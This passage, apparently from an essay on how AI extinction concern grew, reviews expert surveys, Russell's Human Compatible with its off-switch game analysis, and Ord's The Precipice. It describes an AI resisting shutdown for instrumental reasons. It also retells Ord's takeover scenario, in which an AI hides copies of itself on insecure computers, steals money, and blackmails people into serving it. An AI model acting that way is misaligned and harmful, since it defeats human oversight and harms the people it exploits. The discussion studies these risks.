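The surveyors tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and usually offering money. Grace explained in AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that people invited in 2016 would have discovered the question about extinction only after starting the survey. Three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached that question.

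Grace and colleagues also compared their 2016 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. They described the differences as small, but respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, compared with 11.1 for the others, and had about 2,700 citations, compared with about 4,500. The survey therefore under-represents the most established researchers. This probably didn't distort the answers about catastrophe much, since seniority had little effect on such answers in the 2023 survey.

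Grace's best defence is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. In the 2023 survey, people who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median for all respondents was the same, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for the typical answer.

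This reply counters the charge of bias, but it also makes the 5% weaker evidence of expert judgement. If people who have barely considered a subject give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may be closer to a first reaction. A researcher who has discussed the matter only twice and answers 5% is not very different from an American who told a pollster in 2018 that advanced AI sounded bad.

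Grace also replies that hardly anyone could have quit the 2023 survey in irritation at the questions, because 95% of respondents finished it. This reply applies less well to the earlier surveys. In 2022 only 73% finished, and the results for the question about long-run effects include 559 of the 738 respondents. If all the missing respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome zero chance, the share giving it at least a 10% chance would fall from 48% to about 36%. Even under that extreme assumption, a large group of researchers would still be worried.

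The growth of the most worried group is harder to defend, because enthusiasts can make a small minority look much bigger even if they barely move the median. If 5% of all the authors gave disaster at least even odds, and these people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up over 9% of the respondents. This could explain the change since 2016 only if the bias had increased, which is possible because the first survey became famous. Grace notes that it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. However, Grace sent the 2022 invitations under different logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

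The next survey is another reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, even as ChatGPT was bringing the danger into everyday news. Researchers may have become less worried, or the smaller 2022 sample may have included too many worried people. The rise in support for safety research is the more secure finding because it did not reverse.

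### What researchers mean by 5%

The probabilities respondents give might not be meaningful, even if the sample is representative. In 2016, some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. Others estimated when machines could fully take over every occupation, which ought to happen at about the same time, but their forecast was 122 years away. If wording can change a forecast that much, it could presumably also change an estimated chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%.

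One experiment suggests that the effect could be far larger. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

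In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace called the 5% notable but added that it could turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities". By 2025 Grace was more confident in the figure. Grace argued that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something tiny. If high answers came from inexperience with small risks, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers than the rest, but their numbers were similar or somewhat higher.

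These points are reasonable, but they mainly show that researchers did not consider the risk negligible, not that 5% is more accurate than 1%. For judging whether concern receded, the change matters more than the exact level. The wording was nearly the same in 2016 and 2022, so any exaggeration it caused should be similar in both years.

It was also unclear what respondents counted as "extremely bad". To check, AI Impacts added two questions in 2022 about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of existential catastrophe. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a median of 5% for this outcome from AI advances in general and 10% for the same outcome specifically from people's inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since it covers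 only one of the ways the outcome could come about. The estimates are rough, and the difference may be chance, because different people answered the two questions, about 150 for each.

### The sponsors and the choice of questions

The surveys had sponsors with a strong interest in the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, supported the 2016 survey along with the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace replied that funding for this kind of work was easy to find, so the team had little incentive to please anyone. She added that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The team also published its anonymised data, which would make tampering harder to hide.

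A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which questions researchers get. This is the main complaint of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London study. They object that AI Impacts treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and asked them to estimate the probability of extinction, which left little room for other ways of thinking about risk. Grace replies that half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. But AI Impacts introduced those questions in 2023, so her reply doesn't cover the two earlier surveys.

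In the summer of 2024, the London team instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Grace puts the response rate at 4%, while the team puts it at 7.6% because they counted everyone who started the survey. Both figures are much lower than the response rates for AI Impacts' surveys, and the London team offered no payment.

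One researcher, Karanam, sorted the 3,718 answers to the open question by hand after an attempt to do it by computer failed. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Karanam pointed out that the existential risk figure doesn't capture all related concerns, because 4% of answers were about aligning or controlling advanced AI. Even if the two categories didn't overlap, together they made up less than 8% of answers.

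This result is compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with lies might name the lies as the main worry. The AI Impacts questions measure concern, while the London question comes closer to measuring salience.

The London survey took place after ChatGPT's release, when extinction had been in the news for over a year, so it is unlikely that many more researchers would have named it in 2018. But O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer that researchers see AI as a normal technology and not as potential superintelligence. The question allowed respondents to name only one worry, so it can't show that they dismissed the others. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, was inevitable.

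A survey from 2022 gave a result between these two. Grace and colleagues report that another team asked computational linguistics researchers whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. The respondents were only about 5% of the researchers the survey was meant to represent, so nonresponse may be a bigger problem here than in either of the AI Impacts surveys.

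### Why researchers disagreed

Many of the researchers who thought catastrophe was a real possibility also thought public fears were confused. In 2022, 59% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. When AI Impacts asked the 2016 respondents to describe the misunderstandings, the most common answer was that people underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the current rate of progress. Another common answer was the belief that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, which is close to the argument for existential risk.

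Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggested that the less worried experts might be the ones who misunderstand the issue. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with its own drives, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is one of the main steps in Bostrom's argument.

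Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample included AI safety researchers, mostly recruited through a fellowship programme, who would naturally know the terms and take the risk seriously. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

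Field's own experiment also counts against the explanation. Participants answered a set of questions, read a short passage, in some cases one by Russell setting out the danger, and then answered the same questions again. Their opinions hardly changed. A few paragraphs may not be enough to teach someone a new field, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear statement of the argument should have had some visible effect.

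In Field's sample, 77% still agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The same combination of views would explain much of what AI Impacts found between 2016 and 2022, when a growing number of researchers accepted that safety deserved attention without adopting Bostrom's or Russell's view of how likely disaster was.

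### Effective altruists

The effective altruism movement also surveyed its members in most years between 2015 and 2020, asking which problems deserved priority. Global poverty remained the most popular first choice throughout, but the share choosing AI risk grew. This growth fits the idea that concern was increasing in a niche audience while the general public paid little attention. Effective altruists as a whole had not become a movement about AI, since most respondents still put another cause first at the end of the period.

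The surveys of effective altruists are much weaker evidence than the surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts started with a list of conference authors, so it could calculate a response rate and look up the people who had not replied. No one has a list of all effective altruists, so the organisers publicised an open questionnaire through the movement's newsletters, forums and groups, and anyone who identified with the movement could answer. People who read the forums every day were more likely to see it than people who only donated, and the most involved members also tended to give AI a higher priority. The surveys therefore probably overstate support for work on AI among everyone who sympathised with the movement. They may be a better guide to the views of its active core, who were more likely to run its organisations and choose its projects.

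Self-selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. The share of effective altruists choosing AI risk would rise if people already worried about AI joined the movement, or if people who had joined to fight poverty left because they disliked its new direction. In either case, the number of people worldwide who worried about AI might not have changed.

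## Human Compatible: Stuart Russell's case to a general readership

Between 2016 and 2022, a growing share of AI researchers told AI Impacts that Stuart Russell had identified an important problem. In October 2019, Russell published a book about it for people outside the field, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* quotes the book's stated purpose, which was to explain how superintelligence could bring human history to an end and what people could do to prevent that. Russell also hoped to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. The book easily reached the kind of people who edit and read *Nature* and the *Financial Times*, but it is much less clear whether it reached many others.

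### Why a fixed objective becomes more dangerous

Russell criticised what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, he argued that people can't state their objectives completely and correctly, or foresee all the harm that a very capable machine might do in pursuing the wrong ones.

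A badly chosen objective does little damage in a weak system, because the system finds only the obvious ways of achieving it and people can usually intervene. A stronger system can find more ways, including some that nobody thought to forbid. Russell's example was a climate-control system assigned to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, which might do so by reducing the human population to zero. Its designers could add a rule against killing people, but they would still have to anticipate every other harmful method.

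Russell thought a milder version of this had already happened. Social media companies built algorithms to maximise clicks, and in his view the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating what users wanted.

According to Russell, the most common response from AI researchers was that people could always switch the machine off. He replied with Bostrom's point about instrumental convergence, that a capable machine has reason to prevent this because it can't complete its task once it is off. But Russell left out much of the speculation that surrounded this idea in *Superintelligence*, and he did not assume a sudden intelligence explosion. His argument required only that machines eventually surpass people and that designers still give them fixed goals.

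### The three principles

Russell proposed replacing the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell meant his three principles as guidance for designers, not as rules to program into robots, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws were. In the principles, "preferences" cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" includes any choice between options.

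Under these principles, the machine treats an order as evidence of what somebody wants, not as the goal itself. If a person asks for paperclips, the machine should infer that they probably want some paperclips and almost certainly don't want the whole planet turned into them. If it isn't sure, it should ask. Praise is also evidence. A machine built to maximise the number of times its owner says "thank you" might eventually threaten them into saying it, but a machine that treats thanks as a sign of a job well done would gain nothing from threats.

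One possible basis for such machines is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches how someone behaves and works out what goals would explain it. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, credits Russell with pioneering the technique in 1998. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) used an example from the book to explain a hard problem that remains. A robot has good evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents each, but she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot will never learn this, however much evidence it sees, if its designers didn't allow for the possibility. But if they allowed for every possibility, the robot could learn only what she wanted at one particular minute in one particular room. Russell acknowledged that nobody had a working system that solves this.

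### The off-switch example

Russell used an example to show why a machine's uncertainty might make it safer. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner and is uncertain how she will feel about the price. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a version in which the robot assigns the booking a value to her between −40 and +60, with all values equally likely. The robot can book at once, or propose the booking and let her veto it. A veto has a value of 0 to her.

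| What the booking is worth to the owner | Chance | Average value if the robot books at once | Average value if the robot lets her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than zero | 40% | −20 | 0, because she vetoes it |
| More than zero | 60% | +30 | +30, because she approves it |
| Overall | 100% | **+10** | **+18** |

The last row comes from multiplying each average by its chance and adding the results:

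- Booking at once: 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 30 = −8 + 18 = 10
- Letting her decide: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 0 + 18 = 18

The veto is worth 8 points because it removes the bad bookings and keeps the good ones. If the robot disabled its off switch, it would expect to lose those 8 points.

The mathematics came from a paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), which Russell co-authored with support from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, among others. *The Off-Switch Game* proved that if the human is rational, a robot that cares only about her interests never does better by disabling its off switch. It does strictly worse if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her, because her decision gives it information about which is the case. The robot has no similar reason to allow a lightning strike to shut it down, since that would happen whether its plan was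 good or bad.

The result holds even if the robot is fairly confident, but the advantage can become tiny. In Neth's second case, the booking is worth between −10 and +90, so the robot is 90% sure that the owner will like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and letting her decide is worth 40.5.

### What the result depends on

Both sums assume that the owner always approves good plans and vetoes bad ones. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however much is at stake. In the first case, letting her decide is still worth 15.4, more than the 10 from booking without asking. In the second, its value drops to 36.4, so the robot would do better to book without asking. Asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 31% in the first case and just over 1% in the second.

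Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled people as making fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, which is probably true. They still found that the robot's willingness to wait depends on the balance between its own uncertainty and the human's unreliability. Sometimes waiting would be wrong. They pointed out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

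The robot must also remain uncertain. If it were sure of the booking's value, it would gain nothing by asking a perfectly rational owner and would lose by asking one who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different model, in which a robot with an imperfectly rational owner keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

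This is awkward for Russell's third principle, because a robot that learns from human behaviour should become less uncertain over time, and so have less reason to accept a veto. That might be acceptable if the robot were right about what people wanted, since it would seldom need correcting. The danger is a robot that is confident and wrong, like the one that never considered weekday prices. Designers can't simply keep the robot very uncertain, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

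The proof also assumes that designers have already achieved the first principle. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, the only human preference it cares about. It isn't certain which colour that is, so it has some reason to find out. But it would resist being switched off, because the people trying to stop it want many things besides paperclips.

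Even a machine with exactly the right goal may have a reason not to wait if it knows something its owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), also co-authored by Russell, gives the example of a woman who wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on the new system but −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

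If the AI always asks, her best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. In this case the AI could tell her which code it has, but a much more capable machine might know far more than it could explain to her.

Neth adds that the robot must always value free information. If its designers made it especially cautious about worst cases, it might rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it.

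Most of these criticisms came after the book, and they leave intact the more modest idea that machines should not be overconfident about what people want. They do undermine Russell's hope for "provably beneficial" AI, because the proof works only under conditions that nobody knows how to guarantee. For general readers, though, the example made the book more hopeful than *Superintelligence*, which had mostly explained why the problem was hard, because Russell could describe a research programme that had already produced some results.

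### Reviews and readers

Reviewers in the general press mostly liked *Human Compatible*. In *The Guardian*, Ian Sample called it the most important book on AI that year, and in the *Financial Times*, Richard Waters praised its intellectual rigour. In *The Sunday Times*, James McConnachie called it "fascinating and significant", which the publisher quoted in a blurb, but he also wrote that it was not quite the popular book that AI urgently needed, because the technical parts were too difficult and the philosophical ones too easy.

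Gilbey (2019), reviewing *Human Compatible* for *Times Higher Education*, called the book timely and vivid and thought Russell had taken a well-argued middle ground. The religious newspaper *Church Times* also recommended it in *AI and forgetting being human*, which agreed that machines more intelligent than people should worry us, even if they were unlikely to arrive this century.

Some academic reviewers admired Russell without accepting the main worry. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature*. The review aggregator Book Marks classed his review as a "pan", although he praised Russell's discussion of how people misuse AI. Leslie was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive and called Russell's account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". He struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's hypothetical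 robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic.

Dihal, a Cambridge researcher who reviewed the book for *Physics Today*, considered it one of the clearest introductions to AI and often funny. Her main complaint was that too many people were writing about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice was more pressing. She accepted that some brilliant people should study superintelligence, but stressed that it should be only a few.

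Readers who already followed the subject took the book seriously too. Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible* filled a bonus issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised research for people in the field. The economist Robin Hanson was more critical. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he objected to Russell's "obsession with absolute control", which led Russell to reject computer copies of human brains altogether.

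The book made the longlist for the 2019 *Financial Times* and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award. The *Financial Times* announced the longlist on 11 August, almost two months before publication, so it reflects the organisers' opinion of the book, not its sales. There seem to be no public sales figures. The book has about 5,100 ratings on Goodreads, three-quarters of them four or five stars, but these have accumulated since 2019, and many may come from people who read it after ChatGPT made the subject popular.

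### Would real intelligence bring common sense?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, responded to the book in *The New York Times* about three weeks after it came out. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) wrote that Russell's climate machine would be far cleverer than any human yet lack common sense, and she doubted that anyone could build such a machine.

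Mitchell argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self. She thought a machine with general intelligence would have to develop its goals alongside these qualities, as part of human society, and that common sense and social judgement would then restrain how it pursued those goals. She also suspected that people's supposed flaws are part of what makes their intelligence general, so a machine might not be able to have the intelligence without the flaws. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had asked whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered, "perhaps not". Human neurons constantly do elaborate calculations, but people can't use those calculations directly to add up a grocery bill.

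Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that the machine might understand this but would have no reason to avoid the problems, because they would involve things that people had left out of its objective. He wrote that making a self-driving car better at driving doesn't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

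Mitchell and Russell debated on a podcast in February 2021 whether the pursuit of true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said it would be a mistake to credit a machine with superhuman intelligence if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task. The writer concluded that Russell used "intelligence" to mean the ability to influence the future in service of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful.

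This explains only part of the disagreement. If Mitchell were only refusing to call the machine intelligent, it would be just as dangerous. But she also predicted in her article that general ability would not develop without humanlike values, though she admitted that she couldn't prove it. Russell relied on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which doesn't settle this, because Mitchell's prediction was about the machines that people will manage to build. The learning algorithms of the time were better evidence for his view, since they would accept any reward signal, but they were narrow systems and her prediction concerned general ones.

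Mitchell's argument also has a gap, because a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. One commenter on the debate compared such a machine to a person who learns what their parents wanted them to want but keeps their own desires. The argument works only if growing up in human society gives a machine human values as well as knowledge of them, and Mitchell gave little reason to expect that it would.

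Mitchell and Russell also disagreed about urgency. In her article, Mitchell put general AI many decades away, if not centuries. According to the Computing Community Consortium's report on the debate, she thought the risks that deserved attention were surveillance, biased systems and untrustworthy AI. Russell said that AI needed a new foundation and that nobody knew how long this would take or how much time was left. In his article, he had compared the situation to an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, arguing that nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it.

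### What Russell's reputation did for the argument

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex in January 2020, considered it important partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. *Superintelligence* had served this purpose since 2014, but its author was a philosopher and many of its scenarios were outlandish. Russell had co-written the textbook that generations of AI researchers learned from, and he made the same danger sound normal. Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along without being startled.

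Alexander thought Russell achieved this by starting with the present. The book discusses Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, presents their failures as machines doing what people told them to do rather than what people wanted, and only then turns to superintelligence. Brian Christian took a similar route in *The Alignment Problem* a year later. The method made Alexander nervous because he thought alarm about some current problems, such as fake videos, was exaggerated. He feared that people concerned about AI might have no credibility left when they needed it if they kept joining panics that later looked silly.

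Some readers of the review shared this concern. One added that readers also need accuracy to make up their own minds. Another, who had talked with Russell, doubted that Russell was following a rhetorical strategy and thought he had mostly described how he came to believe in the risk.

Alexander's review is better evidence of what the niche audience hoped the book would do than of what it did. He was imagining a general reader, and he was not neutral, because Russell had ended his chapter on the AI debate by quoting Alexander's blog.

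Russell's standing weakened a common dismissal, suggested by Oren Etzioni, that people feared AI because they didn't understand it. That is hard to say of Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Two winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, endorsed the book, and one wrote that it had made them "a convert to Russell's concerns". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these two reveal little about the views of computer scientists in general. Leslie, Dihal and Mitchell all treated Russell as a serious opponent and still disagreed with him. His reputation seems to have brought the argument attention in places that might otherwise have ignored it, but not to have persuaded many people who had already decided that other problems mattered more.

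Russell also had little control over how the popular press reported his views. Dihal retells a story from the book about a World Economic Forum meeting where somebody asked Russell when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed that it would be within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article about his remarks, illustrated with rampaging Terminator robots.

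### The Reith Lectures

Russell's largest platform in these years was probably the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series by a prominent thinker. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) announced that he was the first computer scientist invited to give them. He recorded four lectures around the United Kingdom that autumn. UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) gives 22 December as the broadcast date of the last lecture, on human control over increasingly capable machines.

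Russell's Reith Lectures covered jobs and military conflict as well as extinction. According to World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, Russell warned in the first lecture that a machine won't detect whether its objectives are badly thought out. He also said in that lecture that general AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living. As in the book, he presented the danger as a design fault in a promising technology.

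The lectures are good evidence that the argument had a broadcast audience a year before ChatGPT, and that BBC editors thought it worth four programmes. The publisher marketed a later edition of the book as "from the BBC Reith Lecturer 2021". But there is little sign that the lectures changed what the British public worried about. About two months after the last broadcast, the share of Britons who named AI in YouGov's poll on human extinction was still only 7%.

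## The Precipice: AI as the largest of the risks to humanity

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* came out in March 2020, five months after *Human Compatible*. It was the first book by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher who had helped start the effective altruism movement and who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as well as AI, and judged AI the most dangerous. Readers who picked up the book because they were worried about the climate or the new coronavirus would reach AI only in the fifth of eight chapters, after Ord had argued at length that humanity's survival was precious and far from certain.

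By 2018, Ord had been working for a couple of years on a book for a general audience (*Fireside Chat with Toby Ord*, 2018). He explained his approach in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation of which he was a trustee. He said people who worried about existential risk usually talked about it in a nerdy way, multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of lives. He thought anyone could see that it would be bad to destroy every tradition people had ever tried to protect.

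### The case for caring about the far future

Ord's "precipice" is a period that began with the first atomic explosion on 16 July 1945. Raines (2020) writes in *How to avoid extinction* that humans gained the power to destroy themselves at that point. Ord argued that this power had grown much faster than humanity's wisdom. He expected the period to last a few centuries at most, because people would either reduce the risks or fail to survive them.

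Ord inherited part of his reasoning from his mentor, Derek Parfit. In a comparison retold in The New York Review of Books, Parfit considered world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also end everything humanity might later have become.

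Ord rested only part of his case on people who may never exist. Pummer's *Review of The Precipice* (2020), in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, identified four other arguments in the book, any of which a reader who felt no duty to the unborn could accept. The first is that a catastrophe would harm people alive today. The second is that it would waste the sacrifices of past generations, whom we can repay only by passing on what they left us. The third is that a species that gambles with its future is imprudent, as a reckless person is. The fourth is that humans may be the only beings who can reason about the universe.

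Ord's argument that losing the future would be a disaster does not depend on a view about AI. Once readers accepted it, he only had to tell them which risk was greatest.

### The estimates

For natural risks, Ord could use humanity's record. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each of them, the chance of our getting this far would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about one in 500 million. The true risk must therefore be much lower. No such record exists for technologies that are a few decades old or that nobody has built yet, so there Ord had to rely far more on judgement. These were his best guesses for the next hundred years:

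| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
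| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

AI accounts for more than half of the total. The other risks combine to about 1 in 11. The total assumes that people will respond to the danger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put it at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks.

Much of the book is reassuring. Ord thought that New Zealand would probably come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions, and that even 20°C of warming would leave enough land and water for some people to survive. The loss of every honeybee and other pollinator would cut world crop production by only 3 to 8%. Because Ord played down several familiar fears, readers had less reason to dismiss his figure for AI as scaremongering. The Irish Times, however, wrote that he argued "not entirely convincingly" that biotechnology and AI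 might be far more dangerous than the older threats.

### How Ord reached 1 in 10

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century. If they did, he thought humanity had an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future. That left a 20% chance that it would not, which made the overall risk from AI about 10%.

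Ord took his 50% estimate from AI researchers. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, he cited the 2016 AI Impacts survey, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that outdo people at every task by 2061. Ord's century ran until about 2120, so his estimate was more cautious than that forecast. But when the question was worded to cover every occupation instead, the forecast date was 2138, which Ord mentioned in a footnote. His figure is a fair compromise between the two.

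Ord based the 20% on an analogy and the word of a small group of specialists. He argued that humans, rather than chimpanzees or blackbirds, control the Earth's future because of their mental abilities. If people built something with greater abilities, they would lose that advantage and need a very good plan to stay in control. The few researchers working on such plans, he said, were finding the job harder than they had expected.

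Ord also described how a machine might take over without robots. It could hide copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, take control of millions more, steal money from their owners' bank accounts, and then pay, blackmail or persuade people to act for it. He pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan had won power by convincing others to fight. Ord allowed that the machine might then keep humans alive because it found them interesting, but he argued that a humanity that existed only to serve its purposes would still have lost its future.

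The result depends equally on both inputs:

| Chance that such AI arrives | Chance that humanity then loses control | Risk from AI | All risks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% (1 in 10) | about 18% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% (1 in 20) | about 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% (1 in 20) | about 13% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5% (1 in 40) | about 11% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one of Ord's risks occurs, assuming they are independent. AI remains the largest risk if either of Ord's two inputs is halved, but falls just below engineered pandemics if both are.

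The 20% is the weaker input. In the survey that Ord cited, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if machines surpassed people. Combining that figure with the researchers' forecast of when such machines would arrive would have given Ord 50% × 5%, or 2.5%. He gave more weight to people who worked on alignment. They knew the problem better, but people who expect trouble are also more likely to choose that work. Some researchers may not have counted a loss of control that left everyone alive as "extremely bad", but that view would have to be common to explain a fourfold difference.

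Koehler suggested that the risk might be lower because nobody would switch on a machine that dangerous. Ord replied that the prospect of mutual destruction had not stopped governments from building nuclear weapons. He also expected the evidence about AI to stay unclear, so that some developers would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and the most optimistic would go ahead.

### Disputes about the numbers

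Ord knew that he could be accused of false precision, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them only "serious", since readers could take that to mean one in a million or one in ten. He warned in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even that margin may have been too narrow, because he suggested in the interview that a reasonable person might start with anything from a 5% to a 95% chance of humans losing control to smarter machines. Combined with his estimate of a 50% chance that such machines arrive, that range gives a risk from AI of between 2.5% and nearly 48%.

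Ord's main defence was that the exact figure hardly matters. He said that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% would not be very far from him and should respond in much the same way. He made a similar point to people who thought he was too relaxed. In *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong about his low estimate, one participant quoted his remark in the book that even a 1 in 100 risk "would be a key global priority".

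This is a good reply to someone deciding whether to fund AI safety, but it doesn't defend the idea in the book's title. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Ord called the present unique because humanity could not survive many centuries at this level of risk. The chance of surviving another thousand years is about 16% if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, but about 90% if it is 1 in 100, which weakens Ord's case for calling the present unique.

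The same essay contains a rival estimate. It keeps Ord's 50% for the arrival of such AI but divides what follows into three steps, each with a 10% chance. The AI must be able to take over, have a reason to, and either wipe out humanity or stay in control permanently. The product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, compared with Ord's 1 in 10. To get Ord's 20% from the same three steps, each would need a chance of about 58%. The two estimates therefore differ over whether each step is unlikely or slightly more likely than not, and multiplying the steps turns that difference into a 200-fold gap.

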